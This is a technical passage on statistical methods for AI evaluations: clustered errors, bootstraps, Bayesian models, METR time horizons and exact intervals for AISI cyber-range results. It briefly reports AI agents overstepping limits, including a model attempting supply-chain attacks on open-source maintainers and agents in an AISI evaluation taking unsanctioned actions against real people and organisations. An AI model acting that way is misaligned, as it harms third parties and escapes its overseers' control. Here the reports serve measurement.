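Published logs can save evaluators the cost of retesting a baseline. The EvalEval Coalition's shared format, Every Eval Ever, includes converters for files from popular evaluation programs, including Inspect. If the logs contain the outcome of every attempt, an evaluator can compare a system with the logged results task by task, estimate the noise before spending anything, or regrade the saved work with a better grader. The coalition argues in an article on Hugging Face that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the techniques for shrinking benchmarks. Wang's and Ndzomga's studies both used results that others had already paid for.

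An evaluator who reuses logged baseline runs has to accept the conditions under which they were made. A change in the harness, the limits or the provider's version of the model can look like a difference between systems, and the evaluator can no longer alternate attempts between systems so that server load affects both similarly. The random error in the baseline is also fixed. If the logs contain three runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a comparison on those tasks cannot fall below 0.87 points, however often the evaluator runs the new system. If those three runs happened to score low, every system compared with them will look better than it is. Repeating a few of the logged attempts under current conditions can reveal a large change, though too few repeats will miss a small one.

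## Stating the uncertainty of a score built from many tasks

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and half of the 200 attempts succeed. A common mistake is to treat them as 200 independent results, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points. But five attempts at one task share its difficulty, so they reveal less about other tasks than one attempt at each of five tasks would. With the variances from the running example, 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 within them, the standard error for tasks of this kind is

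$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.10/5}{40}} = 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. A 95 percent interval based on the 3.5 points would contain the true score only about 71 percent of the time.

The 3.5 points are also wrong for the narrower claim. If only these 40 tasks matter, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/200}$, or 2.2 points. Miller rules out pooling all the answers, because several answers to one question are not independent draws, and recommends averaging the attempts at each task first. The evaluator then needs only the $N$ task averages $r_i$ and their mean $\bar r$:

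$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

This formula needs no separate estimate of the variance within tasks, because luck in the attempts already adds to the differences between the averages.

### When tasks are related

The 40 averages may not be independent either. Tasks from one software project share code and tools, so an agent that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They multiply the variance by the design effect,

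$$1+(m-1)\rho_f$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks in each family of related tasks and $\rho_f$ is the correlation between results within a family. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how scores vary when problems share a template, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school mathematics templates into many similar problems. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so further variants of the same template added little information.

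Software projects are much less uniform. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 projects, the typical correlation between tasks in the same project was only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 drawn at random.

Not every grouping adds uncertainty. Qiu also sorted the problems of MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 58 percent of the time when each draw took all its problems from 12 of these groups, but 99 percent of the time when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. The evaluator has to adjust for a grouping only if a new version of the benchmark would contain different groups. SWE-bench needs an adjustment for projects because a new version might use other ones, but a mathematics test that always has the same mix of subjects needs no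 adjustment for subject.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller brought a standard method for related results from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. Let $s_{i,c}$ be result $i$ in family $c$, $\bar s$ the mean of all results and $n$ their number. Apart from the order of the terms, Miller's formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

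For each family, the evaluator adds up the results' deviations from the overall mean, positive and negative, then squares the total. These deviations mostly cancel if the results in a family are unrelated, but if the results tend to be high or low together, the total is large and so is the standard error.

Suppose the 40 tasks come from eight projects with five tasks each, and the agent's success rates in the projects are 90, 80, 70, 50, 50, 30, 20 and 10 percent. In the first project, the five task averages exceed the overall mean of 0.5 by a total of 2.0. The squares of the corresponding totals for all eight projects add up to 14.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{14.5}/40$, or 9.5 percentage points.

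Clustering by project also accounts for luck in the tasks and attempts, because each project's total already includes that luck. When tasks are grouped at several levels, the evaluator should therefore cluster at the highest level where the designers could have picked different groups.

The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it less on two other benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered and paired intervals from item-level results. The paper attributes the threefold increase on DROP to repeated answers to the same question, but in Miller's data the increase came from different questions about the same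 passage.

The method assumes many independent families. With only a few, the formula usually underestimates the standard error, because the overall mean is calculated from the same families and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. If the families are equal in size, a simple correction is to treat the eight project averages as eight observations, which raises the standard error from 9.5 points to 10.2. The evaluator should also replace 1.96 with 2.36, from the t distribution for eight observations, which widens the 95 percent interval from plus or minus 19 points to plus or minus 24. With a single project, the formula always gives zero, because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

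### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The evaluator treats the observed results as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. For the example, one round has four steps:

1. Draw eight projects at random from the eight tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn project, draw five of its tasks with replacement.
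3. Within each drawn task, draw five of its attempts with replacement.
4. Calculate the score of this artificial benchmark.

After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, for which the formulas suffice. It is useful when the score is more complicated, such as a point on a fitted curve, because the evaluator only needs to recalculate the score in each round.

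The steps to include depend on the claim. For a claim about only these 40 tasks, the evaluator keeps every task and redraws only the attempts. Applying that version to a broader claim can go badly wrong, as D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found with DigiWorld. This benchmark has 387 scenarios in 15 mobile apps, and each scenario can start with different data, screen designs and opening screens. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, 95 percent intervals contained the true score this often:

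| Levels redrawn | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

D'Oro and colleagues do not resample the apps, because they regard the apps as deliberately selected. The 95 percent interval therefore applies to new scenarios in the same 15 apps. A claim about mobile apps in general would need a wider interval.

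Some evaluators redraw only the top level and keep everything inside each drawn group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the cluster bootstrap and describes the hierarchical bootstrap, the method in the steps above, as more conservative. One reason is that the observed task averages already differ partly because of luck in the attempts, and redrawing the attempts adds that luck again. For 40 unrelated tasks with five attempts each, the cluster bootstrap gives about the correct 6.5 points and the hierarchical bootstrap about 6.8.

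A bootstrap can resample only the families already in the benchmark. If all tasks come from two projects, every round contains the first project twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the 95 percent interval runs from the lower project's score to the higher one's. The average score over all projects lies between the scores of two randomly chosen projects only about half the time. In Qiu's test on SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained that average 53 percent of the time with two projects and never with one.

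Qiu estimates the correlation within families from other systems' published results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With results from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the widened intervals contained the true score 94 or 95 percent of the time, even when all tasks came from one project. The correlation varies from system to system, so the evaluator should estimate it again once the new results are in. For pass@16 on GSM-Symbolic, even the widened intervals contained the true score only 76 percent of the time when all problems came from ten templates.

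### Small evaluations

An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors assumes that the score is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. A model that answers all 20 questions of a test correctly gets a standard error of zero, although it might well fail the next one. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also have zero width in this case, because every resample contains only correct answers. Formulas such as the Wilson interval avoid this problem for independent pass-or-fail results.

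Uncertainty is harder to estimate when questions are related. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of questions in which each group had its own chance of success. Ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave unreliable intervals when the dataset was small. Only a Bayesian model that estimated the overall accuracy and the spread between groups together gave reliable intervals at every size. The comparison favoured this model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. In further tests, the accuracies differed from those the Bayesian methods assumed, but these methods generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

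### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a general version of this approach. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe it for groups of questions. If a system answers $c_j$ of the $n_j$ questions in group $j$ correctly, the basic model is

$$c_j \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_j,p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

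The logarithm puts success probabilities on an unbounded scale, where 0 means 50 percent, 1 means 73 percent and 2 means 88 percent. The last part assumes that the groups' values $d_j$ scatter around a common mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model therefore pulls each group's estimate towards the common mean, most strongly for groups with few results. For an agent evaluation, the evaluator can write $d_j$ as the sum of an overall mean, a term for the task's family and a term for the task itself.

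A Bayesian model also needs priors, which specify how plausible each value of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is before seeing the results. Luettgau and colleagues' first example uses a prior for $\mu$ centred on 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Its prior for $\sigma$ is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which favours small differences between groups.

A program then draws thousands of combinations of the unknown values, drawing each in proportion to how plausible the priors and the data make it. HiBayES runs four sequences of draws in parallel and discards the first 2,000 draws of each. The evaluator has to check that all four sequences settled on the same values. A standard statistic for this, $\hat R$, should be close to 1. For each quantity, the program outputs the average of the draws and an interval that contains 95 percent of them.

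Luettgau and colleagues applied the model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47 percent for coding (interval 44 to 49) and 84 percent for reasoning (interval 83 to 85). Pooling all the answers would give about 78 percent, because most of the questions test reasoning. The model's overall estimate was midway between the coding and reasoning estimates. Luettgau and colleagues regard the pooled figure as too high, but it measures performance on this mix of questions, while the model's overall estimate gives coding and reasoning equal weight.

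The example also shows how the priors can matter when there are few groups. The prior for $\sigma$ puts 95 percent of its weight below 0.2, but the estimates for coding and reasoning are about 1.8 apart on the logarithmic scale. Each subject's score is based on thousands of questions, which outweigh the prior, but two subjects give very little information about how much subjects vary in general. The interval for overall performance therefore depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator with few groups should refit the model with several reasonable priors and report how much the interval changes.

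The assumption of bell-shaped scatter can also be wrong. In nearly every configuration in D'Oro and colleagues' data, agents either always failed or always succeeded, so nearly all the results lie at the two ends of the scale. Comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real results can reveal such a mismatch.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule makes a finding of equivalence more likely when data are scarce, because a system with very few attempts has a wide interval that easily contains the other. A safer test is whether nearly all the draws for the difference between the systems lie within a margin set in advance.

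*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares four methods on question-and-answer tests and one agent benchmark. Ordinary intervals and a bootstrap of single questions ignore the grouping, and according to the paper, their biased estimates can suggest differences between models that don't exist. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical Bayesian model was the steadiest method on the agent benchmark, where its estimates of the effect of more reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's.

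A steady estimate isn't necessarily right, because a strong prior keeps estimates steady when data are scarce, even if the prior is wrong. The result is still a good reason to use a hierarchical model when there are few attempts, provided the evaluator publishes the priors.

Such a model can also produce intervals for both of NIST's targets. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator averages the estimated success chances of the tested tasks in each draw. For generalized accuracy, they simulate new tasks from each draw's mean and spread and average over those, which gives a wider interval.

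### More variation than independent attempts would produce

In the models so far, an agent's attempts at one task are independent and all have the same chance of success $p$. The share of successes in $K$ attempts then has variance $p(1-p)/K$. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, another 2026 ICML paper, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents.

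They start from the Rasch model used in educational testing, which predicts each success chance from the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then let the actual chance scatter around that prediction. A parameter $\kappa$ sets the scatter, with smaller values meaning more of it, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\left(1+\frac{K-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

For a predicted chance of 50 percent and ten attempts, the standard deviation is 16 points without extra scatter and 26 points with $\kappa$ equal to 4. With that $\kappa$, it stays above 22 points however many attempts are made.

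This extension fitted the data much better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995. But standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters most when two agents have similar scores.

The excess can have at least two causes. Attempts made at the same time may share a slow server or a faulty tool. An agent may also be unusually good or bad at a particular task, which a model that gives each agent a single ability value cannot predict. The number of successes on each task does not distinguish these causes.

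The distinction affects which interval is correct. A standard error calculated from task averages includes an agent's unusual strengths and weaknesses, because they make the averages differ. It does not include a problem that lowers the scores on all tasks in a run at once, which shows up only in the spread between whole runs.

### METR's time horizon

It is harder to put an interval on METR's time horizon than on an average, because the horizon is a point on a fitted curve. METR fits the logistic curve introduced earlier to each agent's results, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The fitted values of the 50 percent horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$ are the ones that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

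METR computes the interval with the hierarchical bootstrap. It redraws families, then tasks, then attempts, fits a new curve each time, and takes the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore accounts for how much the estimate would vary across new sets of tasks of the same kind.

This works well when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so the estimate depended mainly on shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

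If a model solves 80 percent of four-hour tasks, the curve gives a horizon of $4\times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours, where $\beta$ is the curve's steepness. The horizon is 16 hours if $\beta$ is 1, 12 hours if it is 1.25, and 23 hours if it is 0.8. A small change in steepness changes the horizon a lot, and only results on long tasks can determine the steepness in that range. The bootstrap intervals are wide because the artificial suites contain very different numbers of long tasks. If METR redrew single tasks instead of whole families, the number of long tasks would range from about 1 to 10.

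More attempts at the same five tasks would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Given the variances from the running example, the standard error of the success rate on five tasks is 18 points with eight attempts at each and 17 points with unlimited attempts. Adding 20 long tasks, with eight attempts at each, would cut it to 8 points. But long tasks are expensive to create, because METR also needs to know how long people take to do them.

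Too few tasks of the right length had already caused problems with weaker models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range of the best models in 2025. It also examines the 59-minute horizon that METR originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved almost 60 percent of tasks that took people one to two hours, but none that took two to four hours. Those failures pulled the curve down, so the fitted horizon was shorter than tasks that the model usually solved. A method that makes no assumption about the curve's shape would avoid this, but it could use only tasks near the 50 percent point and would give wider intervals.

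Redrawing the tasks cannot reveal an error in the fitting method, because every round uses the same method. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less, probably because the penalty had made the curves too flat. For models that solve most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a much longer task length. According to a personal newsletter, *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026), METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. A 20 percent reduction would lower that to 11.6 hours.

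That change is small compared with the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. But while chance may put one model's horizon too high and another's too low, the mistake inflated the horizons of all recent models and so made progress look faster. METR therefore also fits alternative statistical models in its post to show how much other assumptions matter.

Changing the tasks can affect the estimates more than changing the fitting method. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The bootstrap does not account for such a shift because it assumes that new tasks would resemble the old ones. One of the original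 study's main authors, writing for METR (2026) the same month, said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### What a reader needs to recompute the interval

Tools for all these methods are available, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that researchers use them unevenly. Even when a paper gives a score as "50 ± 3", readers often cannot tell whether the 3 is the standard deviation of a run, the standard error of the mean or half the width of a 95 percent interval. The conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) calls for authors to state which of these they report, which sources of variation it covers, how they calculated it and what they assumed.

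The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per attempt, giving the system, task family, task, run, outcome and any error. With this file, a reader who disagrees with the analysis can cluster differently or compare two systems task by task. It also lets readers check each family separately, which matters because the overall leader may be worse at the work they need. If the tasks have to stay secret, codes can replace their names. The report itself should give:

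- the claim, including whether it covers only these tasks or others like them
- the number of families, tasks and attempts per task, with any missing attempts
- the weights, if some tasks or families count more than others
- the confidence level and the method, including the level at which the evaluator clustered the results
- for a bootstrap, the levels redrawn, the number of rounds and the seed
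- for a Bayesian model, its equation, priors and convergence checks
- for a comparison, the paired difference and its own standard error

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) gives most of these details for its main result. It reports a 90 percent interval from 5,000 bootstrap rounds with seed 2701. Each round redraws tasks and keeps all the matched results for every task drawn. Anyone with the data and code can repeat the calculation exactly.

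A suitable statement for the example with eight projects would be: "The agent succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, with five attempts at each of 40 tasks from eight projects. The 95 percent interval for similar projects is 26 to 74 percent, calculated from the eight project averages using a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom."

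## Judging a few attempts and rare outcomes

Some evaluations consist of a single scenario that would take a skilled person many hours or days. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. On its hardest range, Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to succeed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI ran that model 12 times. When an evaluator has only about ten passes and failures from a single task, the normal approximation is poor, but the binomial distribution gives exact answers.

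### Two intervals for ten attempts

Suppose $x$ of $n$ independent attempts succeed, each with the same unknown chance $p$. The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$P(X\ge x \mid p_L)=0.025, \qquad P(X\le x \mid p_U)=0.025$$

and $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 65 percent, three or fewer would be equally rare. The interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is.

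The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, usually a beta distribution with two parameters $a$ and $b$. These act roughly like $a$ successes and $b$ failures seen before the test. After the test, the distribution for the success rate is

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(a+x,\; b+n-x), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

With ten attempts, the prior can matter as much as the data. The table shows what three evaluators with different priors would conclude from 3 successes in 10.

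| Prior | Expected rate before the test | Expected rate after it | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally plausible | 50% | 33% | 11–61% |
| Beta(1, 9), sceptical | 10% | 20% | 6–40% |
| Beta(9, 1), confident | 90% | 60% | 38–80% |

The sceptical and confident priors each have the weight of ten attempts, so each counts as much as a ten-attempt test. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the two evaluators would expect success rates of 28 and 35 percent. An evaluator with ten attempts should therefore publish the counts, so readers can apply their own priors.

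### The Institute's results on cyber ranges

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions by any model. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model and for GPT-5.5. The Zero Energy results followed in December. The table adds exact intervals.

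| Range | Model | Completed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

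Chance could easily produce the rise from 3 to 6 completions, even though the count doubled. Fisher's exact test holds the total fixed at 9 successes in 20 attempts and calculates how often a random division into two groups of ten would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6. That probability is the $p$-value, which is about 0.37 here.

That doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, this test would find a significant difference only about 12 percent of the time with ten attempts each. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take nearly 50 attempts each. The equal counts of the April checkpoint and GPT-5.5 don't show that those models are equally good either, since a standard 95 percent interval for the difference between their rates runs from −36 to +36 percentage points.

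About ten attempts are enough when the difference between two models is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Even three failures by Sol would give a $p$ of 0.002.

### What a single success establishes

As with the Erdős proofs, a single genuine success proves that a system can do something, but not how often it will. The newer checkpoint was the first to complete Cooling Tower. Its three completions showed that it could, but its success rate could still have been anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Similarly, AISI concluded from the April results that Claude Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself.

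Failures are weaker evidence. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI said that GPT-5.6 Sol might solve Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or a different configuration. The exact interval for a run of failures accounts only for chance under the tested conditions, not for the effect of changing them.

The test conditions also limit what a success proves. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The 23 successes therefore prove only that the two models can solve the range from that position. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can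 do from this starting point, but their success rate from the intended position could be lower because the error made the test easier.

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure problem cut short. With so few runs, the rule for counting crashes can noticeably change the interval. Here, the lower limit is 72 percent if the crashed run is left out (11 successes in 11) and 62 percent if it counts as a failure (11 in 12).

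### Counting steps completed

Measuring partial progress gives more information per attempt than recording only a pass or a failure. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed all 32, so its completion count alone could not distinguish it from a model that got stuck at the start.

Very different patterns of runs can produce the same average number of steps, though. The three complete runs by Claude Mythos Preview account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Claude Opus 4.6. Possibly no run ended near the overall average of 22.

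Converting an average number of steps into a completion rate requires a further assumption about where runs stop. An average of 16 steps could mean that every run stopped at step 16, for a completion rate of 0 percent, or that half of the runs finished and half completed no steps, for a rate of 50 percent. If every step had the same chance of ending the run, the rate would be about 22 percent. Rates of 0 and 50 percent would lead to very different decisions.

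Averaging also treats every step as equally important, though one may take minutes and another hours. When steps come in a fixed order, an early obstacle can hide what a system could do later. AISI reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, a test of attacks on industrial equipment, so the result didn't show whether it was bad at the industrial part. Starting some attempts from a later point would test that separately.

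AISI's charts shade the range between the worst and best run at each level of spending. This range tends to widen as runs are added, so it is not a confidence interval. For normally distributed results, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs, 3.1 with 10 and 3.5 with 15. In the April chart, three models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that. Their shaded bands should therefore narrow by about a third at that point even if the results vary just as much. A later AISI chart, published in July 2026, also plots some models' best attempts. The best of ten normally distributed results is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so comparing one model's best attempt with another's average favours the first model even if the two are equally good.

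### When no failure appears

Evaluators often look for something they hope not to see, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. If the true rate of failure is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

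| Clean attempts | Highest rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 attempts, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the upper bound. The bounds are one-sided because only a high failure rate is worrying here. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $25,000 and 299 about $128,000. Even a 1 percent failure rate would produce about ten failures in a thousand uses.

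A Bayesian analysis can give a much smaller upper bound from ten attempts, but that bound comes mostly from the prior. Suppose an evaluator starts with Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1 percent and puts 95 percent of its weight below 3.0 percent. Ten attempts without the outcome lower that 3.0 percent only to 2.7 percent, so anyone who doubted the prior has almost as much reason to doubt the conclusion.

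Cheaper simulated scenarios allow many more attempts. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, relays the results of one such test. The model acted outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts (12 percent) when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they prohibited it. The exact confidence intervals, 9 to 15 percent and 0.05 to 1.4 percent, are far apart. Ten attempts would have missed the behaviour 28 percent of the time under the first instructions and 96 percent of the time under the second. The thirtyfold drop also shows that a failure rate applies only to the instructions tested.

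### Counting affected runs, model by model

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs, which used seven models.

Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives 16 percent, almost twice the true share of affected runs, 8 percent. Actions are a poor unit because one decision early in a run can lead to several, and reviewers can divide the same behaviour into few or many. AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. A run either contains an unsanctioned action or doesn't, so the binomial formulas can apply to runs.

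Pooling the models is also misleading, as a separate count for each shows.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate of 8 percent does not describe any single model, and it depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI had given all seven models the same number of runs and each model's own rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4 percent. The rate of zero across the other five models is no reassurance about any one of them, because they averaged only nine runs each.

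Fisher's test comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a $p$ of 0.02, but it assumes that the runs were independent and had the same conditions, and neither was true. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so one affected run could lead to others. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. The intervals for both models are therefore probably too narrow. A fair comparison would need new runs with a correct prompt and no way for one agent to leave anything for the next.

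### Setting a safety threshold before testing

A test can support a decision, such as whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards. Two mistakes are possible, and they rarely cost the same. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a real danger, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $\pi$ the probability, given the results, that the system is dangerous. Restricting the system has the lower expected cost when

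$$\pi > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluator should restrict the system once the probability of danger exceeds 5 percent. Waiting for strong evidence of danger would make sense only if false alarms did more harm than missed dangers.

The costs also help determine how many attempts the test needs. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving an agent that fails 5 percent of the time. Every plan in the table meets that condition, but the chance of approving an agent that fails only 1 percent of the time varies widely among them.

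| Attempts | Failures allowed | Chance of approving an agent that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

The shortest plan rejects the safer agent 45 percent of the time. Running 94 more attempts lowers that rate to 7 percent without making the dangerous agent more likely to pass.

The developer has to choose one plan and the tolerated failure rate before testing, for the same reasons as with stopping rules and equivalence margins. If the developer starts with the first plan, sees a failure and then extends the test to 93 attempts, an agent that fails 5 percent of attempts will pass the test 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

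For dangerous abilities, the tolerated rate depends on how often someone could try. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test of ten attempts on the same model would have an 82 percent chance of showing no success. If a threshold is defined by whether a model can do something at all, one success in the test is enough to cross it, but a small number of failures can't show that the model is below it.

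### Average, best attempt and consistency

The attacker's chances depend on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while a customer who relies on an agent every day cares about pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a model completes a scenario 30 percent of the time, pass@5 is 83 percent and pass^5 is 0.2 percent. Both estimates are very uncertain if they are based on only 3 successes in 10 attempts. The exact interval for the success rate then gives a range of 29 to 99 percent for pass@5 and 0 to 12 percent for pass^5.

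Published results often mix these measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 percent on one set of cyber tests and says that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once" on another. A model with only a 21 percent chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would be expected to solve about 20 of 22 at least once if it had ten attempts at each, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the second figure.

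Running times have the same problem. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours. That was the fastest of its 12 runs and cost an estimated $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a budget based on the fastest run would cover about a third of the median cost.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team has measured consistency separately from accuracy. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while overall reliability improved only slightly. All the models had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k, and their token and compute use also varied widely from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways to approach a task. A weak system can also be consistent, as GPT-4o was on the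 hardest GAIA questions.

An inconsistent agent is easier to use if its stated confidence helps predict when it will fail. The Princeton team distinguishes calibration, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, from discrimination, whether its confidence is higher on the tasks it solves. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and solves 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it will fail. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently and has worsened on some benchmarks.

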